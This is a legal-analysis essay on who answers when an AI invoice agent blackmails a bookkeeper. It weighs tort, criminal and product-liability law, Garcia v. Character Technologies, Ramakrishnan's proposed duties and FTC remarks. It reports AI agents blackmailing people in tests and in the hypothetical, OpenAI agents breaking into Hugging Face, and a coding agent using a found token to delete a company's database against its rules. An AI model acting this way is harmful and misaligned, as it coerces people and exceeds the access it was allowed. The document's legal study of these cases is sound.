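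This reasoning fits the developer best, because it published the blackmail result. It could also fit a deployer that read the system card, or one that avoided reading it for fear of what it would find. A deployer that never thought to look was at most negligent under the Model Penal Code, although California's civil instruction on reckless disregard might cover that deployer.

Recklessness is not enough to prove extortion, which requires a specific intent. The Model Penal Code's offence of reckless endangerment covers only danger of death or serious bodily injury. Gervais and Nay suggest that legislatures could create new offences for deploying AI systems without adequate controls, but warn that broad offences could discourage innovation.

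The size of the risk is another difficulty. If, as before, one subscription in 10,000 leads to a threat, a deployer with 100,000 subscriptions should expect about ten threats. It can be almost certain that its agent will threaten somebody, even though the risk to any particular client's bookkeeper is tiny. Tort law sometimes treats a person who knows that harm is substantially certain as having intended it. Courts generally limit this to harm to a particular person or a small group, since otherwise every car manufacturer would intend the crashes it can predict. New Jersey's test for reckless infliction of distress would be just as hard to meet if the court looked at the bookkeeper alone. She would have a better chance under a test that takes account of all ten expected victims and how cheaply the deployer could have protected them.

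Just Security's guide describes three prosecutions that show how much evidence might be needed even for crimes that can be committed recklessly. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, and the jury acquitted. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver but not the company. In California, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 earlier incidents. The guide concludes that an AI developer would probably have to ignore similarly specific warnings before it faced serious criminal exposure. A test in which a model blackmails a fictional engineer is much weaker evidence than 30 incidents with real people. A deployer that had received a series of complaints about threatening emails would be closer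 to Knoller's position.

Federal officials have shown little interest in prosecuting developers without evidence of intent. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, FBI Director Kash Patel discussed AI models that had hacked other organisations. ABC News reports that he wanted to pursue people who create such models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". He said the authorities could not punish people for lawfully creating something that a criminal later altered. Attorney General Todd Blanche said more generally that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. Neither was speaking about coercion, but under Patel's approach, prosecutors would not pursue any of the three companies in the invoice case.

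Paying for damage is separate from punishment. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Senator Josh Hawley suggested a rule for developers: "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu (2026), *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Under such a rule, the bookkeeper would not have to prove anyone's intent, but a court would still have to decide whether her kind of harm counts as damage.

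### Distress and lost money without physical injury

Courts have long worried that negligence claims for distress would be too numerous, too easy to fake and out of proportion to the defendant's fault. One careless act can upset thousands of people. Courts therefore limit these claims, but the limits vary a good deal between states. Utah Courts' *Emotional Distress Jury Instructions* (2017), for example, define the "zone of danger", the area where the defendant's carelessness put people at risk of physical harm. The table compares the main approaches to claims by people who were not physically hurt.

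| Approach | What the claimant must show | The bookkeeper's position |
|---|---|---|
| Impact rule (a few states) | Some physical contact, with exceptions | Fails, because there was no contact |
| Zone of danger (Utah and others) | Exposure to a risk of physical harm | Fails, because she was never in physical danger |
| Direct victim (California) | Serious distress, and a duty owed to her in particular | Distress probably serious enough, duty uncertain |
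| English law | A recognised psychiatric illness, and a ground for a duty such as physical danger or an assumption of responsibility | Has a diagnosed illness, duty uncertain |

California is among the more generous states. It treats a claim for negligently caused distress as ordinary negligence, not a separate tort, according to Justia, a legal information site. The claimant can be a direct victim or a bystander who saw someone else get hurt. The Supreme Court of California narrowed the bystander category in *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989), refusing compensation to a mother who had not seen or heard the car accident that injured her son. The bookkeeper did not witness an injury to anyone else, so she would have to be a direct victim.

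A claim for negligently causing distress requires a duty that the defendant assumed, that the law imposed, or that arose from the defendant's relationship with the plaintiff, according to the law firm Vondran Legal. The bookkeeper had no relationship with any of the companies. Her best precedent is *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), in which a doctor wrongly told a woman that she had syphilis and instructed her to tell her husband. The marriage broke down, and the court allowed the husband to sue for his distress, although he was not the doctor's patient, because the mistake was bound to affect him. The bookkeeper could argue similarly that an instruction to get invoices paid is an instruction to put pressure on people like her.

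But California's courts have since read *Molien* narrowly. In one case, a pharmacist misstated the directions for a child's medicine, and the parents unknowingly gave the child an overdose. The Supreme Court of California held in 1993 that the parents were not direct victims, because the pharmacist's duty was to the child. If parents who gave the overdose themselves could not recover, a stranger who received an email may also struggle to recover. The American Law Institute's more recent summary of tort law is somewhat more favourable, because it also supports claims for serious emotional harm in certain activities and relationships where carelessness is especially likely to cause it. Debt collection might be such an activity, but she would have to persuade a court of that.

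Product liability does not necessarily avoid these limits. Justia notes that lawyers can adapt California's instruction for bystanders to strict product liability, so that someone who sees a defective product injure another person can claim for the shock. But nobody was physically injured in the invoice case. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is clearer, because it defines personal injury to include medically recognised damage to psychological health. The bookkeeper's anxiety disorder would qualify, but fear and embarrassment alone would not.

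Courts also limit negligence claims for pure economic loss, which is lost money that does not result from injury to the claimant's person or property. In 2019, the Supreme Court of California refused to let local businesses recover income lost because of a large gas leak. The main exceptions involve a special relationship, as when a professional gives careless advice to someone who relies on it. English law takes a similar approach. A victim who gives in to an agent's threat and pays from their own savings suffers this kind of loss, and would usually do better to demand the money back from the business that received it.

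The bookkeeper's $100,000 in lost wages and treatment costs is different because it results from her illness. A court that compensates her for the illness can also award the wages and treatment costs. If it does not, it would probably treat the lost wages as pure economic loss and reject that claim too. Nearly all of her $400,000 therefore depends on whether a court will compensate her for psychiatric harm.

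### The claims the bookkeeper has left

On the current facts, she has no realistic claim for defamation, disclosure of private facts or duress, and no company has committed extortion. A claim for intentional infliction of distress would probably fail. Her remaining claims are negligence against any of the three companies and, if the agent counts as a product, product liability against the developer and the deployer. In a state with an impact or zone-of-danger rule, the negligence claim would probably fail before the court considered whether anyone had been careless. In California or England, she could at least argue that one of the companies owed her a duty. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan has proposed widening the duty of care, which could make that argument easier.

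Evidence from inside the companies could also revive the claims that depend on a state of mind. Suppose the deployer's records showed that its staff had seen earlier threats, noticed that debtors paid faster after receiving them, and left the agent unchanged for that reason. A jury could then infer that the deployer wanted its agent to frighten people into paying, which would make the threat an intended one. The bookkeeper would have a much stronger claim for intentional infliction of distress, and a prosecutor might have a case for attempted extortion.

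## The view that the developer should answer for its model

The case for holding the developer liable begins with its ability to change the model. In the invoice case, the small business could have checked its outgoing mail and the deployer could have required a person's approval, but each could protect only the people its own agents contacted. The developer trains the model that all its customers use and can test it in thousands of scenarios before release. If the model threatens people in those tests, the developer can retrain it once and reduce the danger for everyone.

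Ketan Ramakrishnan adds two arguments in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first is that a developer makes both the agent and its disposition to misbehave, whereas an employer only hires the person who commits a fraud. The second is that developers know far more about their models than regulators, courts or victims do. Many leading outside testers used to work for the developers and still depend on them for access to models, so a victim may struggle to find an expert who will testify against a developer.

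California's courts give similar reasons for strict product liability. They consider whether the defendant can make the product safer, whether it can spread the cost of compensation, and whether the victim may be unable to reach anyone else in the supply chain. The first two clearly apply to a developer. The third matters if the deployer is a start-up that cannot pay $400,000.

People who want developers to pay disagree about which law to use. Many scholars favour product liability, and so do lawyers for people harmed by chatbots. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, with two changes that would help someone like the bookkeeper.

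### Whether a model is a product

Strict product liability applies only to commercially distributed products. The American Law Institute defines a product as tangible personal property, but includes other things, such as electricity, when people distribute and use them in a similar way. A model is a very large set of numbers, and most customers use it over the internet without receiving a copy.

Courts disagree about whether comparable software is a product. In 2023, a federal court in California held that some features of social media platforms could count as products, while a California state court held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims proceed. A Missouri appeals court treated the ride-hailing company Lyft's app as a product in 2025. Ramakrishnan considers the question open for AI models.

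In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued the first major ruling on a chatbot, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The ruling addressed the defendants' request to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling did not establish that anyone was at fault.

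The judge noted that courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products. But Garcia had also complained about the app's design, including the lack of an age check and the chatbots' imitation of human mannerisms. The judge held that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. In *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, Sayidali compares this distinction to the one between a physical book of sonnets and the sonnets themselves.

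This distinction may help the bookkeeper more against the deployer than against the developer. The deployer chose the features of the invoice agent that most resemble an app's design, which are its access to the mailbox and its ability to send emails without approval. The developer supplied a model with a tendency to write threats, which is closer to expression. The bookkeeper could answer that the agent did more than express something, because it searched for a secret, chose a person with authority to pay and used the secret against her. That is a good argument for treating the tendency as a design flaw, but *Garcia* did not involve an agent of this kind, so it does not settle the point.

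The court also let Garcia's negligence claim proceed, because releasing the app had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. It dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, saying that Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact and that the conduct was directed at her son, not her. The bookkeeper was the target of the threat, but her claim would also fail if physical contact were required.

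### How *Garcia* ended and what followed

Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases in January 2026. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling on whether it was a product.

Most of the later litigation concerns ChatGPT. In February 2026 a judge coordinated a group of suits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (California Superior Court, 2026). According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs in the twelve suits allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and caused psychological harm. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). OpenAI wanted it dismissed because the family had also sued in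 state court (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Neither order decided whether a model is a product. More cases are on the way, including three that Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced in October.

In another suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's defence that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That defence would be harder for a developer to use in the invoice case, where no human chose to commit the wrong.

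### Free speech and Section 230

The defendants in *Garcia* argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case, because the chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds a great deal of precedent for this argument. American courts have repeatedly dismissed claims that a film, game or song led someone to suicide or murder.

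The judge accepted that the company could assert its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. In her view, the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are expressive. She relied partly on an opinion by US Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, which raised the possibility that when a company leaves a decision to AI, no human has made an expressive choice. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls the analysis "cursory". The criticism has some force because people plainly use chatbots to receive information and ideas. Another court could well decide differently.

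Even so, the defence looks weak in the invoice case. The First Amendment generally does not protect extortionate threats by humans, and giving a model's threats more protection would be odd. The bookkeeper was also not a user who wanted to receive the message.

Developers might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. *Garcia* does not discuss Section 230. Social media companies have raised it, with partial success, against claims that their platforms are addictive. In its 2023 *Order granting and denying in part*, the federal court in California dismissed some of the product claims and let others proceed.

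A social media company can argue under Section 230 that its users wrote the posts, but the statute does not protect a company for content that it helped to create. In the invoice case, the model wrote the threat, using a fact about the bookkeeper's health from her old email. The developer would have to argue that the model's words came from someone else, and the operator's one-line instruction and the old email give that argument little support.

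### A general-purpose model in someone else's product

The rules on components give developers a better objection. A company that makes a part for someone else's product is liable if the part was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in building the part into the finished product and the combination made that product defective. Otherwise, the company that put the finished product together is responsible for it.

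In *Garcia*, the court applied these rules to Google. The complaint alleged that Google engineers had first built the underlying model at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property to the app, and that the app could not have run without Google's computing services. The court found these allegations sufficient, though Character Technologies' use of similar technology that Google had made public would not have been enough on its own. Google denied making the app "or any component part of it", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* describes a complex history in which Google licensed the technology and rehired key engineers after Character Technologies had separated from Google.

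An ordinary supplier of models has no such history with its customers. The developer in the invoice case sells access to many businesses and may not know that one of them collects debts, so the bookkeeper would have trouble showing that the developer substantially participated in building the invoice agent. She would do better to argue that the model itself was defective. In the published tests, models doing ordinary office work with access to email resorted to blackmail, so the behaviour does not depend on debt collection.

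The developer would respond that the deployer's instructions produced this particular threat. That is partly a factual question, which an expert could investigate by running the model many times on the same mailbox, with and without the deployer's instructions. If the model made threats at a similar rate in both conditions, that would support holding the developer liable. If it made them only with the deployer's instructions, the developer would have a strong defence.

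#### When someone changes the model

A manufacturer is usually liable for defects a product had when it left the factory. The manufacturer may escape liability if a later owner substantially changes the product in a way the manufacturer could not have expected. Giving a model a name and a page of instructions should not count as such a change, because developers sell models for this use.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, is harder to classify. If the deployer had fine-tuned the model on its most successful collection letters, some of them menacing, the deployer might have caused the model's tendency to threaten. But developers often provide the fine-tuning service and can monitor how customers use it. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer may be negligent for failing to monitor this use, even if its original model was not defective.

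The argument for holding the developer liable also changes when the developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. The developer can no longer correct every copy or see who is using it. But it controlled the training and testing before release, and it chose to give up the ability to correct every copy later.

Product liability may not apply when a developer gives its model away. Ramakrishnan thinks it arguably would if the developer did so for commercial advantage, such as more demand for its other services, but almost certainly wouldn't if the developer had no commercial motive. Courts could extend the rules, but everyone in the chain of distribution can be liable for a defective product, so a hobbyist who put the free model into a free app might then have to pay too. Negligence law avoids this problem because each person is liable only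 for their own lack of care.

### Proving a defective design

American courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case about a teenager's suicide, rely on this test.

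No ordinary business expects invoicing software to blackmail people, so the bookkeeper has a simple argument under this test. It should not matter that she never bought the software. The *Garcia* court noted that Florida had extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders after every other state to consider the question had done so, and a person who receives a collection agent's emails is an easily foreseeable bystander.

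Her type of injury is a bigger obstacle. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have rarely allowed product liability claims for emotional harm, even from customers. In a New Jersey case, vegetarians who were served meat at a restaurant could recover nothing for their distress under either negligence or product liability. The bookkeeper's diagnosed illness makes her claim more serious, but the limits on claims without physical injury could still defeat it. The ChatGPT cases may clarify California law on this point.

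Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs a design's risks against its benefits. California's standard instruction favours plaintiffs because once the bookkeeper proves that the design was a substantial factor in harming her, the developer must prove that its benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible when the defendant made the product, how much that design would have cost, and how much worse the product would have performed. Many other states make the plaintiff prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

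#### Training as a safer design

Anthropic's experiments on reducing blackmail are useful evidence of a safer alternative. Extra training on 3 million tokens of ethical advice cut one model's average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%. Three million tokens is very little text for model training, so a developer would find it hard to call the method impractical or expensive. It could still argue that the training made the model worse at other things, but it would need evidence.

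The same figures bear on causation. The bookkeeper must show that a safer design would probably have spared her. If the safer model misbehaves only in situations where the original would have done so too, a rough estimate is:

chance that the training would have prevented the threat = 1 − (rate after training ÷ rate before training)

A fall from 22% to 1% gives a chance of about 95% that the method would have prevented the threat, well above the 50% she needs. Training on examples of an AI simply declining to misbehave cut the rate only to 15%, which gives a chance of about 32%. A developer that omitted only this weaker training could argue that the threat would probably have happened anyway. To meet the standard on these figures alone, she needs a method that at least halves the rate.

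The estimate also assumes that the improvement carries over from the tests to debt collection. Some of the training Anthropic tried did not carry over to new situations, so her expert would have to show that the proposed method does, and that it works on this developer's model.

Timing could be just as important. Anthropic published these results in May 2026, so another developer that had finished its model in 2025 could argue that nobody outside Anthropic knew of the method when it made the product. This defence is weaker if the developer runs the model on its own servers, because it can replace the model at any time. The bookkeeper would say that the relevant date is when the developer last supplied the model to the deployer, and that by then it could have supplied a safer one.

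A safer design does not have to be perfect, so developers cannot avoid liability just by showing that no known training removes the behaviour completely. Car makers cannot prevent every death in a crash, yet a car can still be defective because its fuel tank is in a needlessly dangerous place. The developer's defence succeeds only if no feasible method would have substantially reduced the behaviour. In that case the bookkeeper would have to argue that nobody should have sold the model. Courts generally accept that argument only for very dangerous products with little social value, and a general-purpose model is too useful to qualify.

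#### Whether "design" is the right word

Ramakrishnan doubts that the idea of a design fits models well. An automated process of trial and error finds a model's weights, so in Ramakrishnan's phrase they are "discovered rather than designed". The developer's real failing may be that it tested the model too little before releasing it, and a jury asked to compare alternative designs could overlook this.

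Tech Justice Law's recent complaint in *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* illustrates the difficulty. It concerns a man who survived a suicide attempt after weeks of conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint includes claims for design defect, but one of its main allegations is about how the company worked, that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week. Defenders of product liability point out that lawyers can use such evidence in a product claim. *Lines* also includes negligence claims, but Ramakrishnan replies that juries usually hear the claims together, so the focus on design may distort how they judge the developer's conduct.

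### Warnings and unexplained malfunctions

Garcia's failure-to-warn claim survived because she said she would have stopped her son using the app if she had known the dangers. No warning to the bookkeeper herself would have helped, so she would have to argue that the developer should have warned the businesses using its model more clearly. If a clearer warning would have led the deployer to require approval for sensitive emails, the lack of one caused her harm. Some courts presume that people follow adequate warnings, which helps plaintiffs. But her claim against the developer would be weaker if the deployer already knew about the blackmail tests, because a further warning might have changed nothing. Whether the system card was an adequate warning is part of the dispute over published test results.

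Product law also has a malfunction doctrine for plaintiffs who cannot identify the defect. In many states, a jury may infer a defect from a kind of failure that normally happens only in defective products. For example, a driver whose new car suddenly loses its brakes may not need to find the faulty part. The bookkeeper could argue that an invoicing agent has malfunctioned just as clearly when it commits blackmail.

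But the plaintiff usually has to rule out other likely causes, such as misuse or a later change to the product. The bookkeeper would need the agent's logs and the deployer's instructions to show that neither the deployer nor the small business had prompted the threat. Even then, the inference might not show which company's part of the product was defective.

### Ramakrishnan's wider duty of care

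Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because product liability depends on commercial distribution. Negligence can also cover cases where a developer uses a model internally, shares it privately with a tester or fails to prevent its theft. OpenAI, for example, was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face.

However, this view has a serious gap, which Ramakrishnan calls the remedial black-hole problem. If a careless developer releases an AI sales agent that defrauds someone, the victim has lost only money, so the usual limits on claims for pure economic loss would defeat a negligence claim. The law would treat the developer much like the owner of an escaped parrot whose chatter about the stock market misleads a passer-by. Most people would see a large difference between the two cases, but the ordinary duty rules do not reflect it. The limits on claims for distress leave a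 similar gap for the bookkeeper.

Ramakrishnan proposes that developers have a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. A developer would be liable only if the victim proved that it had been careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. As an alternative, Ramakrishnan suggests liability for economic or emotional injury when a model violates clear safety expectations held by consumers or third parties. Other companies in the supply chain might owe similar but narrower duties.

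The proposed duty is deliberately limited to serious wrongdoing by an agent that the defendant itself made. A general duty to avoid causing distress would let people sue a developer for retiring a chatbot they had grown attached to, and one to prevent fraud by others could make a programming teacher liable for a student's later crimes.

Ramakrishnan gives four reasons for courts to adopt it:

- Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and those governments may have held back from regulating them as a result.
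- Courts have created new torts before when the law fell far behind ordinary ideas of right and wrong, as they did for invasions of privacy.
- Courts are more willing to protect people from economic loss when they depend heavily on someone else's care.
- The developer made the agent and gave it its dispositions.

The argument from promises is the least convincing for the bookkeeper. She did not rely on any promise, and Ramakrishnan accepts that covering someone in her position would stretch the usual rule that holds people to their representations. The argument from having made the agent is stronger and has some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising an employee, although the loss was purely financial. The majority stressed that the bank knew, or should have known, that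 the employee was especially likely to commit fraud. The bookkeeper could compare the employee's record to the model's results in blackmail tests. But the developer cannot watch everything its model does for its customers, which makes its task different from the bank's supervision of one employee.

Courts would also have to decide which conduct is close enough to a human wrong. An agent that tells a client it will sue over an unpaid invoice is applying lawful pressure, so the new duty would not cover that email. It would cover the email the bookkeeper received, because a human who sent it to obtain payment would be attempting extortion. This proposal matters more to her than the other one because it would give her a duty to rely on in states that allow few claims for distress, though a court would first have to adopt it.

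### Letting a jury infer carelessness

Even if the developer owed a duty, the bookkeeper would have to prove breach, and the developer holds the evidence about training and testing. Ramakrishnan expects victims of extreme misbehaviour to find enough evidence eventually, but the cost and uncertainty of finding it could lower their settlement offers or discourage them from suing.

The second proposal is a malfunction doctrine within negligence law. If the plaintiff shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the judge should let the jury decide whether the developer was careless, even if she has no other evidence of breach. The jury could still find for the developer. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. Under either version, the plaintiff would still have to prove injury and causation.

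Ramakrishnan suggests three ways to define a malfunction. It could be an act that would be an intentional tort or crime if a human did it, one that violates clear expectations of safety, or one that goes against the developer's specific intentions for the model. The blackmail email would meet the first two definitions and very probably the third, since no reputable developer intends its model to threaten people. Courts could also begin without a precise definition, as they once did with product defects.

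The doctrine extends *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a jury infer negligence from certain kinds of accident. The classic example is a barrel that falls from a warehouse window. Barrels rarely fall when warehouse workers are careful, so the fall is evidence of carelessness. A threat made by an AI is less clear evidence of carelessness if even a careful developer's model sometimes makes one.

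The inference can still be sound, depending on how much careful training reduces threats. Suppose a carelessly trained model makes a threat in 20% of its opportunities and a carefully trained one in 1%, and both get the same number of opportunities. These figures are invented. The table shows the probability that a threat came from a careless developer's model.

| Share of models from careless developers | If care cuts the rate to 1% | If care cuts the rate only to 15% |
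|---|---|---|
| Half | 95% | 57% |
| One in 20 | 51% | 7% |

The objection that no training fully removes the behaviour is weak if good training removes most of it, but much stronger if careful developers do only slightly better than careless ones. Evidence about training methods therefore matters in negligence as well as in product liability, and a judge might want some of it before accepting that a model's blackmail is normally a sign that its developer was careless.

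Ramakrishnan also considers the objection that if plaintiffs could reach a jury more easily, they would have less reason to investigate, and the public would learn less about how developers manage risk. One answer is that it is unfair to make an injured person with a good claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits others. Another is that plaintiffs will probably investigate anyway, as the detailed allegations about rushed testing in the early chatbot cases suggest.

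Another difficulty is that the threat may indicate carelessness by more than one company. An older version of *res ipsa loquitur* requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm, and no company had exclusive control of the invoice agent. The modern version requires only that such accidents usually result from negligence by a class of people that includes the defendant. The bookkeeper could use that version against the developer, but the developer might produce records of thorough training and testing and argue that the careless act was letting a debt-collection agent send emails that nobody had read.

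## The view that whoever deploys or runs the agent should answer for it

People who would hold the deployer and the small business liable think the choices those two made matter more than who trained the model. The small business decided to use software to chase its clients for payment and gave the agent access to its mailbox. The deployer built the agent for that purpose and let it send emails that nobody had checked. Both businesses benefited from the agent's work, and either could have stopped it. If the bookkeeper sued the developer instead, the developer would reply that it never set out to collect anyone's debts.

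An incident in April 2026 illustrates why they put so much weight on access. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent had a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The agent broke the written safety rules PocketOS had given it, but it never went beyond the access it had. Likewise, the invoice agent could not have threatened the bookkeeper without a mailbox to search and an address to write from.

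### What the FTC chairman said

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces American consumer protection law, spoke about AI agents at a Reuters event in Austin, Texas, on September 25, 2026. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* calls his remarks the clearest message yet from the Trump administration on liability for autonomous agents. According to WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026), Ferguson said he would continue "to resist this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said AI companies had announced that agents broke loose, but the audit trails showed that the agents "were instructed to go do things and they did it". He concluded that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences.

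The comparison works for an agent that someone told to hack a website, but less well for spontaneous coercion, where nobody gave the instruction. If starting an agent and giving it a goal counts as wielding it, Ferguson's remark implies that the small business is responsible. But WCBM takes him to mean the people who designed, instructed and deployed the tool, which could include all three companies. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the FTC's investigation concerns two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the safety evaluator METR.

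Ferguson's record also suggests limits. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. According to Brinsa, he argued that the seller of a product with lawful and unlawful uses is responsible only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025. By then, the government had told the agency in the AI Action Plan to review past investigations for theories of liability that unduly burden innovation (Holland & Knight, 2026). Ferguson's test fits the invoice case poorly, because the small business had no unlawful purpose for the deployer to know about.

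Brinsa notes that no rule, statute or court ruling supports the Austin remarks. Zweifel-Keegan thinks they nonetheless create a de facto federal standard, under which companies need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions were granted and what limits were enforced. One speech is weak support for that conclusion, but such logs would be the bookkeeper's best evidence of what the small business and the deployer did. She could not sue under the FTC's main statute herself, because only the agency can enforce it.

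### Software as the user's instrument

Ferguson's idea resembles an existing rule. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of agency law that courts often follow, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, its user is in the same legal position as the user of any other malfunctioning instrument. Under this approach, a court would treat the small business as having used software to send the threat, and would not have to decide whether the software resembles an employee.

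The best-known application of this view is a small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for bereaved travellers. It wrongly said that customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, and the airline refused him the refund. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

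*Moffatt* helps the bookkeeper less than it first appears to, because the tribunal also found that Air Canada was negligent in not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline owed Moffatt a duty because Moffatt was a customer who relied on its information. The bookkeeper is not a customer and did not rely on anything. With other instruments, too, a court will usually ask whether the user was careless, as when a driver's brakes fail without warning and the car hits a pedestrian.

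So under the instrument rule, users can't excuse themselves by blaming the software, but the rule does not make them liable regardless of fault. (California has a statute to similar effect.) The rule also does not satisfy a legal requirement of intent when the user had none. The law professor Paul Ohm made this point about hacking at a Senate hearing in September 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ohm agreed that agents do not act independently of their creators, but warned that the federal computer crime statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally.

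The rule is also hard to apply when two businesses use the same software. The agent sent the threat from the small business's mailbox and in its name, so that business is the obvious sender. But the deployer ran the agent and wrote its standing instructions.

#### *Mobley v. Workday*

An American case about hiring software deals with a supplier in the deployer's position. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants using Workday's software. Every company rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Federal discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was one.

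Judge Rita Lin allowed that argument to proceed in July 2024. Workday's customers had allegedly handed over the job of rejecting applicants, and Workday's software was "participating in the decisionmaking process", not just applying the employers' criteria. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* notes that the ruling relied heavily on the degree of automation and the authority the AI had. The judge saw nothing in the discrimination statutes that distinguishes handing a task to software from handing it to a person.

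The agent in *Mobley* is the company Workday, as Chang makes clear in *Algorithm as Agent*, so the case is not a ruling that software can be a legal agent. Chang separates suppliers that take part in a decision from those that only provide a tool, such as a database that does not score applicants. Like Workday, the invoice agent's deployer belongs in the first group, because its system chose whom to press and how.

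In May 2025 Judge Lin let applicants over 40 from across the country join the age discrimination claim against Workday, after the company disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* reports that the court has approved a notice to potential members and ordered Workday to produce its customer list. On June 22, 2026, the judge refused to dismiss most of the latest claims, including one under California law for applicants outside the state. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools do not make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

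The bookkeeper could use the reasoning in *Mobley*, but she would need a different legal basis. *Mobley* depends on a statute that makes an employer's agent directly liable, and she has no such statute for threats. She can sue the deployer for its own carelessness whether or not it was the small business's agent. Agency would matter only if she wanted to hold the small business liable for the deployer's wrong, and the deployer would then normally have to count as the business's employee.

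Under the Restatement, an employee is an agent whose principal has the right to control the manner and means of the work. Chang argues that this right counts even if the principal rarely uses it, and that Workday's customers have it because they can cancel the contract, change the settings, audit the results and override individual decisions. These powers may be enough to make Workday an agent, but they seem too limited to make a software company the employee of a small subscriber. A customer can also dismiss a plumber, yet plumbers are usually independent contractors. One federal appeals court, which Chang cites, requires "much more significant and intrusive" control for an employee than for other agents.

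### Treating the agent like an employee

A court could instead compare the software itself to an employee, although existing law does not do so. The court would then ask whether a human collector who sent the same email would have committed a wrong, and whether that wrong was within the scope of the job. Scope is difficult to decide for intentional wrongs, because employers rarely want them.

In *Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995), an ultrasound technician sexually assaulted a pregnant patient under the pretence of examining her. The Supreme Court of California held that the hospital was not vicariously liable. The job had given the technician the opportunity by putting him alone in a room with the patient, but the court reasoned that the assault also had to be an outgrowth of his work, and that his motive was unrelated to his job.

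The same court had reached the opposite result in *Carr v. Wm. C. Crowell Co.* (1946), where a building contractor's employee threw a hammer at a subcontractor's worker during a dispute about the construction job. The contractor was liable even though throwing the hammer did nothing for its business, because the quarrel came from the work and the two men had no other reason to fight.

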